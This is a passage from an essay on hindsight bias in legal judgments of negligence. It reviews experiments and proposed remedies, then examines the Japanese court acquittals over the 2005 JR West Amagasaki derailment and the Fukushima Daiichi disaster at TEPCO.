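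| Second study: chief executive's legal responsibility (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Learning of the bankruptcy changed these professionals' opinion of the plan more than their estimate of the odds, so outcome bias may be a greater danger here than hindsight bias. The second study's result for legal responsibility is hard to interpret because Strohmaier and colleagues asked the uninformed group how responsible the chief executive would be if the company went bankrupt, so both groups were judging a bankruptcy.

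Strohmaier and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they believed in free will, which earlier research had linked to readiness to punish. In the second study, the bankruptcy raised the estimated probability by about 12 points among strong believers and 3.5 points among weak believers. Belief made no such difference when the company was saved. They infer that a wish to blame contributes to the bias, although they did not measure that wish directly. If they are right, the bias could be worse after a disaster that killed many people. In an older study of anaesthetists described by Peters, ratings of a colleague's care as appropriate fell by 31 percent when the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary.

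### From a short case to a long trial

Experiments that use short invented cases let researchers change only the outcome. Nobody can do this with a real disaster, because no second court has heard the same evidence without knowing what happened. The experiments therefore give good evidence that knowing the outcome can change a legal judgment, but they are a poor guide to how often it changes the result of a trial.

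Peters lists several features of real trials that might weaken hindsight bias: the stakes are higher, the facts are fuller, and jurors must deliberate together and answer for their decision. But a clear explanation of an accident tends to strengthen the bias, and Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that thinking harder does not remove it. A long trial would still give the defence time to show how confusing the warnings had looked, so the net effect is hard to predict.

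Professional judges usually have to give written reasons, which a higher court may review. A judge who tries to justify a finding of foreseeability from documents that predate the accident may discover that they do not support it, or may pick out the documents that suit a conclusion already reached. Kamin and Rachlinski asked participants for written explanations only after they had given their verdicts, so the experiment does not show whether a duty to give reasons reduces hindsight bias.

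Some of what looks like bias in these experiments may be a fair inference from the accident to what the defendant knew. Sanchirico thinks some of the experiments do not control for this inference and so may overstate the bias. The objection is weaker against Kamin and Rachlinski, who gave both groups the same witnesses and documents, although a juror could still suspect that the city had left something out.

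A bias against defendants does not necessarily lead to too many findings against them. Peters describes American research in which jurors distrusted people who sue, and one study in which doctors won 58 percent of the malpractice trials that their own insurer's consultants had called indefensible. In criminal trials, the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt also favours defendants. The judges in the Japanese acquittals may have avoided hindsight bias, or they may have been affected by it but still found the evidence too weak to convict.

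The probabilities in these experiments are also much larger than those of a rare disaster. Kamin and Rachlinski set their threshold at 10 percent, and the insolvency specialists gave average estimates between 24 and 52 percent. The lowest probability any of these researchers gave participants was 5 percent, in one of Kneer and Skoczeń's tests. Below that level, it matters whether the bias adds to the probability or multiplies the odds. If knowing the outcome adds ten percentage points, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 10. If it doubles the odds, as it roughly did for Fischhoff's students, the same chance becomes about 1 in 500. The first error could easily lead to an innocent manager's conviction, while the second might not change the verdict. Estimates that start near 50 percent cannot show which error is more likely, because the two rules give similar results there.

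### Warnings and instructions

Telling people to ignore the outcome is the easiest remedy to use in court. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a strong version on a third group of students. The judge told them at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently, and at the end he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20. He asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. The city's lawyer added that without a flood the operator would have looked like a waste of money. Still, 14 of the 25 students (56 percent) held the city liable, compared with 58 percent in the ordinary trial. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a reduction of more than 20 points, so it does not prove that such instructions are useless. But earlier researchers had tried warnings, encouragement and small payments for accuracy, and according to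 Peters none reduced the bias much.

A 1998 study by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, which Peters also describes, had a better result. Of the mock jurors who did not know the outcome, 29 percent found negligence, compared with 57 percent of those who did. The figure fell to 37 percent, removing more than 70 percent of the difference, when the defence lawyer's closing speech urged jurors not to second-guess the defendants and accused the other side of wanting the jury to be a "Monday-morning quarterback", someone who criticises Sunday's football after seeing the result. However, a persuasive defence speech would lower findings of negligence even if it did not reduce hindsight bias. To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to test the speech on a defendant whose conduct looked careless from the start.

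### Taking the outcome out of the question

Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, greatly reduced hindsight bias with a simple intervention. They explained the bias to 90 participants from psychology courses and gave them short descriptions of scientific studies with two possible results each, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. For one of the studies, participants saw the actual result and had to estimate its probability as if they did not know it. Their average estimate was 58.85 percent. On the next page, the researchers showed them the same description without the result and asked them to try not to use what they had just read. The average fell to 49.22 percent, very close to the 49.83 percent that people gave when they had never seen the result.

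Participants were told both times to ignore the result, so the instruction alone cannot explain the drop. Salmen and colleagues think that people take a result printed beside the question as a sign that it is relevant, and its removal as a sign that a different answer is now called for. The improvement was still present two weeks later, when 64 of the participants judged the studies again without seeing the results. They gave an average of 54.2 percent where they had last answered without the result on the page, and 63.2 percent where they had last answered with it.

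This is encouraging, but it does not show that people recovered the judgment they would have made without knowing the outcome. With only two possible outcomes, people who split the difference would also average near 50 percent. Nor could participants reliably tell which of their answers resembled hindsight. A court could imitate the method by assessing foreseeability from a file containing only documents written before the accident. But its judges would already have spent months hearing about the accident, while the students had read one sentence about a result.

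### Considering other outcomes

Most of the successful remedies make people work out how things could have gone differently. In a 1994 study by Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers, people from an Arizona jury pool judged the auditors of a company that had gone bankrupt. According to Peters, learning of the bankruptcy cut the auditors' average rating from 4.91 to 2.97. The rating rose to 4.21 when participants estimated the chances of better outcomes and suggested another better outcome themselves, removing roughly two thirds of the effect. In another study, neuropsychologists who knew the correct diagnosis listed a piece of evidence for each of three possible diagnoses, and their remaining hindsight bias was not statistically significant.

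Kamin and Rachlinski think their instructions may have failed because jurors only had to imagine alternatives, while people in the successful studies had to write down reasons. But Kneer and Skoczeń found that people may not need to write anything. They showed some readers of the story about the strawberry farmer both possible endings, one with a fatal flood and one without, and then told them which had happened. The flood no longer made a significant difference to whether these readers thought the farmer negligent. Perhaps describing an alternative in full reduces hindsight bias, while just asking people to imagine one does not.

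The method can also overcorrect. Peters reports a study in which people who explained one alternative showed no hindsight bias, while those who explained several rated the actual outcome as less likely than did people who had not been told the outcome. This is a serious risk after a rare disaster, because it is easy to think of ways the disaster might not have happened. A judge who listed enough of them might conclude that a foreseeable accident had been unforeseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan noted in 2016 that nobody had tested the technique on judges deciding criminal negligence, and that it would be hard to make sure judges used it.

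### Estimating first, or asking an expert

Kneer and Skoczeń also tested two remedies that deal with the probability directly. In one, participants estimated the chance of a flood before they learned whether it had happened, and again afterwards. In the other, an expert witness told them the chance had been 5 percent. The table shows how much the fatal flood changed participants' judgments, measured by Cohen's *d*, with no remedy, with each of these two, and when participants were shown both endings.

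| Judgment | Estimating first | Expert's figure | Both endings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.55 → 0.29 |
| Farmer's reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 → 0.49 | 0.78 → 0.25 | 0.83 → 0.22 |
| Negligence | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.61 → 0.28 | 0.60 → 0.12 |
| Blame | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.38 | 0.94 → 0.48 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.18 → 0.83 | 1.18 → 0.63 | 1.22 → 0.44 |

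Estimating first helped only a little, and none of the reductions in the flood story was statistically significant. It helped more in the speeding-driver story, where the differences in probability and negligence were no longer significant, although the difference in blame rose from 0.52 to 0.68. A court could hardly use this remedy after a famous disaster, because everyone in the courtroom already knows what happened and it is too late to ask the judges what they would have expected.

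The expert's figure almost eliminated the difference in probability estimates, which is unsurprising because participants had just heard the answer. More usefully, it also reduced the differences in negligence and blame. But it would presumably have had a similar influence if it had been wrong, and Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should therefore use such testimony with extreme care. Participants also heard no opposing expert, whereas the parties in a disaster trial can call experts who disagree. The judges must then choose between estimates when they already know which one the disaster seems to confirm.

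An expert who knows the outcome may be biased too. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information the defendant had at the time, for example in a medical malpractice case. They accept that this would not work in a widely publicised case, since it would be difficult to find, for example, a seismologist who had not heard about Fukushima.

### Splitting the trial

If warnings do not work, a court could try to keep the outcome from the people who judge the defendant's care. Wexler and Schopp proposed this in 1989 for lawsuits against psychiatrists. Kamin and Rachlinski thought it might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but saw enormous practical difficulties. American courts sometimes split civil trials, but usually to decide liability before hearing about the amount of damage, so jurors still know that there was an accident. In a mock-trial study by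 Horowitz and Bordens, which Peters cites, defendants won more often when the trial was split this way, though plaintiffs who won received more money. Defendants may have won more often because jurors heard less about the injuries, so the result does not isolate the effect on hindsight bias.

Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler suggested a version that hides only the defendant's choice. For example, if a food factory can treat its waste with a chemical that makes infections less likely but cancer more likely, jurors could decide which option was better before learning which one the factory chose. But this works only when either choice could have caused the harm that led to the lawsuit. If a safety device would have prevented the accident, jurors can infer from the trial itself that the defendant didn't use it.

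German criminal courts probably could not split a trial, according to Palo Alto University's summary. For constitutional reasons, only the judge who decides the case could limit the information, and would have to see it first. The offence also requires that the defendant caused a harm he could foresee, so the court must know what the harm was. Japan's offence of professional negligence creates the same difficulty.

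### Standards fixed before the accident

Since none of these remedies is reliable, a court might do better to avoid making a fresh estimate of the risk. Jeffrey Rachlinski, co-author of the flood experiment, developed this idea in a 1998 article, *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, which argued that American law already reflects an understanding of the bias. According to Peters, Rachlinski proposed that in negligence cases, where a reliable standard existed before the accident, the court should ask whether the defendant met it. What other hospitals did in a given year, or what a regulation required, is usually on record, so jurors can answer this question without imagining how likely the accident once looked.

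Rachlinski's favourable example was medical malpractice, where American courts traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their profession. At least one court explained this as a way to keep juries from judging in hindsight. He also supported barring juries from hearing evidence of repairs and improvements made after an accident. The same reasoning would apply to evidence that Japan later required automatic train stops at curves.

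In American courts, the business judgment rule limits company directors' liability for decisions that turned out badly. One court, quoted by Rachlinski, gave hindsight as a reason for the rule: "a reasoned decision may seem a wild hunch viewed years later". Under the rule, courts mostly ask how the directors reached a decision, which is a more lenient test than whether the decision was sensible. Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani considered a similar standard of good faith for doctors but preferred splitting the trial.

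A whole industry can be careless, so its usual practice is not always a reliable standard of care. Learned Hand made this point in the *T.J. Hooper*, where he wrote that an entire trade may have been too slow to adopt new safety devices. American courts therefore usually treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. Rachlinski thought they should defer to it more often, but he accepted that custom is a poor guide in some conditions, such as when companies and the people they might injure cannot bargain with each other, or when one side knows far more about the danger. Both conditions apply to residents near a chemical plant, who have little say in its safety spending and seldom see its risk assessments.

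Peters also objects that deference to custom would help only defendants. In one Californian study, just one in ten negligently injured patients made a claim, so careless doctors escaped most of the cost of their mistakes. Hindsight bias might partly make up for this by making doctors pay more for the mistakes that reach court. This is a serious argument about compensation and deterrence in civil law, but a weak one for criminal trials, where it would justify wrongly punishing one defendant because others had escaped.

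Pre-existing standards are most useful for familiar accidents, where regulators and companies have had many chances to learn what works. For a hazard that nobody in the industry has experienced, there may be no relevant rule, and common practice may be to do nothing. A court that relied on common practice would avoid hindsight bias but would also acquit every company that had overlooked the same danger.

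## How specifically an accident must be foreseeable: the JR West acquittals

Common practice helped acquit everyone tried over the 2005 derailment, but the judges first had to decide how narrowly to describe the accident. Any railway manager knows that a train may overturn if it takes a curve too fast, but far fewer would have predicted a derailment at one particular curve near Amagasaki. The same accident can therefore be foreseeable under the broad description but not under the narrow one.

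An accident somewhere on a railway can be far more likely than an accident at any particular curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a railway has 2,000 similar curves and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a derailment in any year. The chance of at least one derailment somewhere in 50 years is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(2,000 × 50), or about 63 percent. For any given curve it is about 0.05 percent. The managers should expect an accident, but they have no reason to expect it in one place rather than another. Once it has happened, everybody knows the place, and it seems natural to ask why nobody protected that curve. Hindsight makes the accident look more probable, and people also use details they learned afterward to define the accident that the managers should have foreseen.

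### What set this curve apart

The sideways acceleration of a train on a curve is the square of its speed divided by the curve's radius. When JR West cut the radius from 600 metres to 304, the acceleration at any given speed nearly doubled, and the company lowered the curve's speed limit from 95 km/h to 70. A train could now overturn on the curve at about 105 to 110 km/h, which was below the 120 km/h allowed on the straight, so a driver could obey the limit on the straight, fail to brake for the curve, and overturn.

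After the derailment, the transport ministry told railways to calculate an overturning index for their curves. The index measures how much weight comes off a train's inner wheels if it enters the curve without slowing down. At 1, those wheels carry no weight and the train begins to tip. The ministry wanted automatic train stops wherever the index reached 0.9. The curve where the train derailed scored 1.33. The 2012 judgment of the Kobe District Court, which the Courts of Japan publish online, gives comparable figures for 129 JR West curves, only two of which scored higher.

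The formula behind the index dates from 1972, but the judges found no Japanese railway that had used it to choose which curves to protect. A calculation might not have revealed the danger anyway. On the day of the accident, JR West announced that the train should have overturned only at 133 km/h. Its engineers had left out the effect of vibration and assumed the cars were empty. A manager who had asked for the same calculation in 1996 would have been told, wrongly, that a train could take the curve at 120 km/h without overturning.

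The curve looked more or less unusual depending on what it was compared with. The figures below come from the Kobe judgment and the Supreme Court's decision.

| Group of curves | Number |
|---|---|
| All JR West curves with a speed restriction | 7,749 |
| JR West curves tighter than this one | More than 2,000 |
| Main-line curves between stations in JR West's Osaka branch, with a radius of 304 metres or less | 80 |
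| JR West curves without an automatic train stop where the limit fell by 50 km/h or more | 4 at most |

### The ruling on the head of safety

The case against Masao Yamazaki covered the period from December 1996, when the new curve was finished, to June 1998, when he left the company. Prosecutors claimed he had actually known that a train might derail there. The Kobe District Court examined the facts from which he had supposedly learned this, and asked whether each would have drawn his attention to this curve among all the others.

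One was JR West's own safety programme. The company was fitting automatic train stops at curves with a radius below 450 metres on its busiest lines. The rebuilt curve was now tight enough to qualify if its line joined the programme. But none of the 65 curves the company had protected by the time Yamazaki left reached 0.9 on the ministry's later index, so the company's criterion was a poor guide to where a train might overturn.

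The prosecution also relied on the new timetable of March 1997, which raised the number of rapid trains towards Osaka from 34 to 94 a day. It said these trains approached the curve at or near 120 km/h. The judges found that the timetable had plenty of slack and that rapid trains needed to reach only about 100 km/h, which is below the overturning speed. Later revisions removed the slack, and speeds close to 120 km/h were not unusual after December 2003, so the prosecution had in effect attributed the conditions of 2005 to the line in 1997.

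The most striking warning was an accident in Hokkaido on 4 December 1996. A freight train with a drowsy driver ran down a long slope and overturned at about 118 km/h on a 300-metre-radius curve. Three weeks later Yamazaki attended a meeting whose papers listed it as an accident that a newer type of train stop would have prevented. The accident was a close precedent if it is described as a speeding train overturning on a tight curve. The judges thought it quite different, because the freight train had gained speed downhill and the approach to the Amagasaki curve was flat. They also noted that no railway had reacted by fitting speed-checking train stops to its curves.

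In their closing argument, the prosecutors fell back on a broader claim, saying it was enough that a driver might someday, for some reason, enter the curve too fast. The judges agreed that this was foreseeable in a sense. But they thought such foresight hardly differed from a vague unease and was too weak to oblige Yamazaki to pick out this curve and order a train stop for it.

The judgment is unusually explicit about its *ex ante* standpoint. The judges wrote that, in hindsight, JR West's analysis of overturning risk had fallen short of what one would expect from a leading railway, and they accepted that people could fairly criticise Yamazaki for a lack of foresight. But they treated this as a retrospective assessment, separate from whether he had broken a criminal duty at the time.

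### The Supreme Court's decision

The three former presidents were less involved in the details than Yamazaki had been. The trial court found that they could not have concretely foreseen a derailment at this curve, and the Osaka High Court agreed. The Supreme Court of Japan unanimously upheld the acquittals in 2017.

The court's reasons all concern what could have drawn a president's attention to this curve before the accident. No regulation required automatic train stops on curves. Only three JR group companies and 13 of 113 private railways had installed any, and the Kobe court had found that some of those 13 had placed the equipment where it could not keep a speeding train out of the curve. No operator chose which curves to equip by assessing the risk that a train would overturn. JR West's presidents left such decisions to the head of railway operations and seldom saw information about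 individual curves, and nobody in the company seems to have thought this curve more dangerous than others. The court concluded that the presidents could not have recognised it as especially dangerous among more than 2,000 similar curves.

The judges take an *ex ante* approach, although their decision does not mention hindsight bias. They repeatedly specify the law and practice "before the accident", and they refuse to hold the presidents to an index that the ministry adopted afterwards.

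The court-appointed lawyers had argued that the presidents needed to know only that a train would derail if its driver went far over the speed limit. The court held that, on these facts, such general knowledge could not create the duty alleged. In a supplementary opinion, Justice Yoshinobu Onuki reasoned that if knowing that drivers sometimes fail to brake were enough, JR West would have had to protect a great many curves at once. He thought it excessive to use criminal punishment to compel this when the law did not require it and most railways had not done it. The presidents therefore had to be able to foresee a derailment at this specific curve.

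Onuki also considered whether JR West had knowingly put off the work or had some reason to avoid finding out about the danger, but he saw no sign of either. The company was already fitting train stops along the line, including at this curve, and they came into use in June 2005, two months after the derailment. His remark suggests he might have taken a different view of a manager who had deliberately avoided finding out about the danger.

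### Concrete foreseeability and a vague sense of danger

Japanese criminal lawyers disagree about how definite foresight has to be. The vague-danger theory (*kigukan-setsu*) requires only that the accused had grounds for an unease too strong to dismiss. The rival view requires concrete foreseeability: the accused must have been able to foresee the kind of harm named in the offence and the essentials of how it would come about. Maeda writes that the courts take the second view but allow some abstraction, so the accused need not have been able to foresee who would die or when. If the deaths are hard to foresee directly, a court may look for an intermediate event that would make an ordinary person expect them, which in the railway case was a derailment.

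In the Ikoma tunnel decision of 2000, the Supreme Court accepted a fairly abstract kind of foresight. A technician had left out an earthing plate and could foresee a fire, but perhaps not how it would start. This is compatible with demanding foresight of a derailment at one curve, because the cases differ in what was hard to foresee. The technician knew exactly which connector he was working on and had created the fault himself, so only the steps between the fault and the fire were obscure. In the JR West case, everyone understood how a speeding train overturns, but it was hard to know which curve needed attention.

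The prosecutors found better support in cases about hotel fires. In 1993 the Supreme Court held the president of the Hotel New Japan responsible for deaths in a fire because he could easily foresee that guests might die once a fire broke out, even though nobody could have predicted when, where or why one would start. Legal scholars have objected that courts using this test skip over the unlikely first event and consider only what would follow from it. The argument about what would happen once a driver went far over the speed limit has the same form.

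The judges in both railway cases answered that the hotel president had known of specific defects. Two upper floors lacked both the sprinklers required by law and the fire compartments allowed as a substitute, and the fire authorities had repeatedly told the hotel to correct its failings. In a commentary on the 2017 decision, the criminal-law scholar Masato Okabe adds that protecting a single building is a much smaller task than protecting curves across a railway network. But he points to a 1990 fire case in which the Supreme Court imposed a duty to take every possible measure, whether or not a regulation required it. The lack of a rule about curves therefore cannot have been decisive by itself.

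Okabe reports that another scholar, Takaaki Matsumiya, reads the JR West decision as a rejection of the vague-danger theory, but Okabe thinks the court applied the theory's method. In his view, even a slight possibility of harm can support a duty if the duty is equally light. For example, foresight worth 20 points supports a 20-point duty but not a 60-point one. JR West had met the lighter duty by gradually installing train stops, and the prosecution wanted to impose the heavier duty of equipping this curve first.

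He finds the same reasoning in a 2001 judgment of the Tokyo District Court on a doctor accused over blood products contaminated with HIV. The doctor could foresee that the products might infect and kill haemophilia patients, but not that this was highly probable. The court therefore asked whether an ordinary specialist would have used them, given their benefits and the risk as it then appeared, and acquitted him.

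Onuki's opinion supports Okabe, though Onuki was writing only for himself. He wrote that the foresight required depends on the duty in question. The two readings lead to the same verdict for JR West's presidents, but they would differ for a modest precaution, such as ordering a survey of the network's curves. On Okabe's reading, a general awareness that trains can overturn might be enough to require such a survey.

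### The case against the acquittals

A critic can answer the figure of 2,000 curves by pointing out that JR West was designing this curve itself and did not have to search an old network for a hidden danger. In March 1991 it had raised the line's top speed from 100 km/h to 120 km/h, and the Kobe District Court found no evidence that anyone had then reconsidered the design. The 50 km/h drop in speed at the curve was clear from the posted limits alone, and at most three other unprotected curves had the same drop. Equipping this curve would have cost between 0.8 and 1.2 million yen, and the train that derailed already carried the necessary on-board equipment.

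Another railway, JR Central, also had a rule under which the Amagasaki curve would have qualified for a train stop. In February 1998 it began fitting train stops at curves where drivers were expected to start braking at a speed at least 40 km/h above the curve's limit. At Amagasaki the difference was about 45 km/h.

The judges gave several answers to the argument about speed gaps. JR Central's rule came into use only four months before Yamazaki left, and he did not know of it. The rule was also a poor guide to danger, because a train that failed to brake could not have overturned on any of the five curves the rule selected. Drivers who had worked the line in Yamazaki's time did not testify that they had feared derailing there.

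Choosing the drop in speed as the obvious warning sign is also open to hindsight bias. Before 2005, Japanese railways selected curves by radius, traffic, gradient or drop in speed, and each criterion picked out different places. Someone who knows where the train derailed will naturally prefer the criterion that picks out that curve. To show that the drop in speed was not chosen in hindsight, the prosecution needed evidence from before the accident that railway engineers regarded it as the best guide, and the judges found none.

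This defence is stronger for Yamazaki than for Takeshi Kakiuchi, who became president in April 2003. By the end of that year the timetable was tight and JR Central had been using its rule for more than four years. Kakiuchi had also taken part in the September 2003 decision to equip the line. The prosecution therefore accused him of failing to give this curve priority. The Supreme Court did not discuss the timetable change and relied on reasons that applied to all three presidents, including how little they heard about individual curves.

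Protecting every curve, the obligation that worried Onuki, would probably have been affordable if the expense were spread over several years. If the price for this curve was typical, equipping 2,000 curves would have cost roughly 1.6 to 2.4 billion yen. In 1997 JR West approved 7.2 billion yen for a new train-stop system on its main trunk line alone, and after the derailment it fitted train stops to 1,292 curves. Onuki gives no estimate, and his objection does not depend on one, because he thought it wrong to punish managers for omitting a measure that no regulator demanded and most railways had not taken.

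The old objection that managers are safer from conviction if they don't notice a risk is especially strong here, because a president who never asks for a ranking of dangerous curves will have no reason to single one out. After the 2017 decision, Japan Today quoted Hiroshi Yasuhara, a retired judge who advises bereaved families, as complaining that the higher an official's position, the harder it is to establish criminal responsibility for a major accident. But delegation cannot fully explain the acquittals, because the courts also acquitted Yamazaki, whose own department was in charge of train stops.

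Prosecutors might have avoided part of the difficulty by instead accusing the managers of failing to set up any method for comparing curves. For that duty, it might have been enough to foresee an accident on some curve. Prosecutors would then have had to prove that a proper comparison would have identified this curve in time for the company to protect it. JR West's mistaken figure of 133 km/h suggests how uncertain that was.

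Maeda takes seriously the complaint that those who neglect research escape liability. He thinks a court could well find criminal negligence if the operator of something as dangerous as a nuclear plant admitted that it had never simulated an accident caused by an earthquake or tsunami, or that it had no department to collect warnings. He accepts that the same might be true of railways, to a lesser degree. But he considers the JR West acquittals correct under existing law, under which negligence still depends on what an ordinary operator could have foreseen from the accidents known at the time.

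## Judging from early March 2011: the TEPCO acquittals

In the railway trials, judges asked whether a manager could have picked out one curve among thousands as dangerous. Fukushima Daiichi was a single plant, and TEPCO already had a calculation showing that a tsunami could flood it. The TEPCO courts therefore had to decide how strong the evidence of a danger must be before executives commit a crime by failing to act on it.

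That evidence began with the Long-Term Evaluation, a report that a government earthquake body published in July 2002. It covered tsunami earthquakes, which shake the ground weakly but raise large waves. The Long-Term Evaluation stated that one of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, a strip that includes the sea off Fukushima. In March 2008 an engineering affiliate of TEPCO used this forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the south side of the plant, where the ground was ten metres high.

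### The duty and the date

The trial court first considered what the accused should have done. The prosecution argued that TEPCO should have built seawalls to keep water off the site, barriers to keep it out of the buildings, and watertight rooms for vital equipment, placed spare cooling equipment on high ground, and kept the plant shut until all four measures were complete. But it did not claim that work begun when the executives first heard of the danger would have been finished in time. According to the Tokyo High Court (2023), the trial judges concluded that only a shutdown could have prevented the accident. The deciding question was therefore whether the executives had a duty to stop the reactors by early March 2011.

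Judging foresight as of early March 2011 helped the prosecution, because the judges could consider almost nine years of studies and briefings. But its case was weakened by resting on a duty to shut down the plant, which the judges considered so burdensome that they required the danger to have been more clearly foreseeable. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity. No regulator had ordered it to stop the plant, and it would have had to convince local governments, officials and a neighbouring utility that stopping was necessary. The High Court added that an unreliable power supply could also put lives at risk.

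The prosecution also said that preventing the accident with certainty would have required TEPCO to keep the reactor vessels full of water during the shutdown. The trial judges replied that this idea came from knowledge gained after the earthquake, and that doing so would have been technically difficult at the time. They counted this among the reasons a shutdown was hard to demand.

On appeal, the prosecution argued for a lower standard, under which foresight good enough to require a seawall would be enough for a conviction. It reasoned that running a plant without a necessary seawall is an impermissible risk, so the duty to shut down follows automatically. The High Court answered that the prosecution itself had built its case around the shutdown. This is a fair procedural answer, but it doesn't settle whether an operator had to justify running an unprotected plant, as the prosecution thought,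 or somebody had to justify stopping a licensed one, as the judges thought.

### What the executives knew

The courts then went through what each of the three men had learned before the earthquake.

| Date | Executive | What he learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2008 | Muto | The 15.7-metre result, possible defences, and his staff's doubts about the forecast behind it |
| 31 July 2008 | Muto | A breakwater would take about four years or more, and nuclear operators had no common approach |
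| Early August 2008 | Takekuro | The forecast gave a high water level, but Muto thought it unclear and wanted outside experts to study it |
| 11 February 2009 | All three | A manager's remark that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres could come |
| April or May 2009 | Takekuro | The 15.7-metre result, the forecast's low reliability grade, and a study that would take several years |

At the June meeting, Muto's staff told him that the Long-Term Evaluation gave no clear basis for its forecast and was unreliable, but that TEPCO would have to use it. Since 2006 the regulator had been asking operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, and specialists involved in reviewing the results wanted the forecast included. Muto asked for more detail and for work on possible defences.

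In July he decided that TEPCO would keep using its existing method for the recheck and ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast. TEPCO would then build whatever defences the study showed were necessary. He also told his staff to check the plan with outside experts, who in the end did not oppose it. The prosecution accused him of accepting his subordinates' doubts without testing them. The High Court replied that he had questioned his subordinates about the forecast, that a senior manager in a large company could rely on the responsible department, and that his decision was far from unreasonable.

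It is less clear how strongly the staff pressed for defences. The criminal judges did not accept that the staff had urged Muto to build them. In a civil suit by TEPCO shareholders, the Tokyo High Court (2025) found that the June meeting had lasted at least an hour and a half and that the staff had come to get a programme of defences approved. Everyone who had not already heard the 15.7-metre figure was startled by it. Muto testified that the discussion never reached defences, but the civil judges did not believe him.

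The case against Katsumata was the weakest. He had heard that some people expected a very large tsunami, but the judges found no evidence that anyone had told him where that estimate came from or how reliable it was.

### How safe the plant had to be

The trial judges accepted that the immense harm a nuclear accident can do mattered, but they warned against giving the gravity of the result too much weight. They reasoned that because nobody can predict tsunamis exactly, an operator obliged to guard against every possible one could never run a plant, even though the law allowed it to. They based the required level of safety on society's views at the time, which they inferred from the regulations, guidelines and review standards then in force. They concluded that the law had required protection against natural disasters that people could reasonably predict from scientific knowledge at the time,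 not a guarantee against any release of radiation.

The prosecution wanted the judges to use the public's plain wish for absolute safety instead. In a 2025 commentary, Maeda defends their refusal. He argues that a court judging negligence must weigh an activity's value along with its danger, and that the judges were right to do so even for nuclear power. He also mentions a stricter view, that criminal law permits no risk at all where an accident would be irreparable. The scholar he quotes for this view denies that courts may demand only precautions that leave a private operator profitable, but Maeda does not read him as opposing all weighing of value and danger.

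The judges also compared TEPCO with others who knew of the Long-Term Evaluation. Tohoku Electric did not apply the forecast at its Onagawa plant, and a government nuclear safety organisation reviewed and approved the company's report. The Central Disaster Management Council, which the prime minister chairs, did not plan for earthquakes of this kind off Fukushima, and two prefectures left them out of their flood maps. In 2009 the nuclear regulator classed a revised edition of the evaluation as "reference information", the lowest of its three categories. The prosecution objected that the council and the prefectures were planning for ordinary towns rather than nuclear plants, but the High Court found no sign that they had left the forecast out for this reason.

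No operator had shut a plant because of the forecast, which was strong evidence on the duty the court was considering but weaker evidence that TEPCO had taken enough care. Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant, began tsunami works there in December 2008 and finished them in September 2009. It raised an embankment and fitted flood doors and shutters, which was more than its official recheck required. The civil judges noted that the doors were not properly watertight. They also recorded that some people at Japan Atomic Power had asked why TEPCO was putting the matter off, although the company eventually accepted TEPCO's plan.

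The trial court also relied on the fact that no official or outside expert had told the executives to close the plant. This fact supports their defence less than it seems to, because TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre result until four days before the tsunami.

### A realistic possibility

The High Court asked whether the available information would have made the people running the plant recognise a "realistic possibility" (*genjitsuteki na kanōsei*) of a tsunami higher than ten metres. It did not attach a number to the phrase, but contrasted it with a possibility that nobody can rule out and that has little positive evidence behind it. The judges accepted that no operator could ignore the Long-Term Evaluation, since leading specialists had prepared it for the government. They still found it inadequate, for several reasons.

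One was the thin reasoning behind the forecast. The experts knew of three tsunami earthquakes along the trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, none of them off Fukushima. They still treated a strip about 800 kilometres long as a single zone, reasoning that the plate boundary had the same structure throughout and that they could not say where the next earthquake would occur. They cited no further research to support this. In 2002 a TEPCO engineer emailed a committee member to ask for the basis. The member replied only that opinions had differed and that the committee had decided such an earthquake could happen anywhere.

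The earthquake body's own grades were another reason. In March 2003 it rated the reliability of its forecasts from A (high) to D (low). The Japan Trench forecast received an A for the earthquake's size but a C ("somewhat low") for both its location and its probability. The High Court thought the two Cs together implied quite low reliability.

According to the civil judgment, the earthquake body had explained that the C for probability described how certain the figure was, not how imminent the earthquake was. The true probability could therefore have been higher or lower than the estimate. The prosecution argued that the C for location meant only that nobody could say where in the zone an earthquake would strike. The grades support the judges' finding that the forecast rested on little data, but they do not show that the danger was small.

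Experts also disagreed. Several seismologists had published papers suggesting that the seabed sediments thought to contribute to tsunami earthquakes differed between the northern and southern parts of the trench. In a survey for its own research, the Society of Civil Engineers asked specialists to divide a total weight of 1 among competing views.

| Survey | Only where such earthquakes had already occurred | Anywhere along the trench |
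|---|---|---|
| 2004, five seismologists | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2004, all respondents | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 2009, eleven specialists | 0.35 | 0.65 (0.32 for smaller fault movement in the south, 0.33 for full size everywhere) |

The High Court refused to treat these averages as proof of wide acceptance because the answers varied greatly, the respondents seemed to understand the questions differently, and the surveys had not followed the procedure that American specialists recommended for measuring expert opinion. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but the surveys still make it hard to call the forecast a fringe opinion.

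The judges also objected to the method behind the 2008 calculation. TEPCO's affiliate had used a method published by the Society of Civil Engineers in February 2002, which included no earthquake model for the sea off Fukushima because there was no data from a tsunami earthquake there. The affiliate instead modelled the 1896 earthquake as if it had occurred farther south, then varied the assumptions to find the worst result for the plant. In the judges' view, this added a kind of uncertainty that the method was not meant to handle. They raised the same objection to an August 2008 calculation based on the 1677 earthquake, which gave a tsunami height of 13.6 metres. A model of an earthquake in the year 869 gave about nine metres, below the level of the main buildings.

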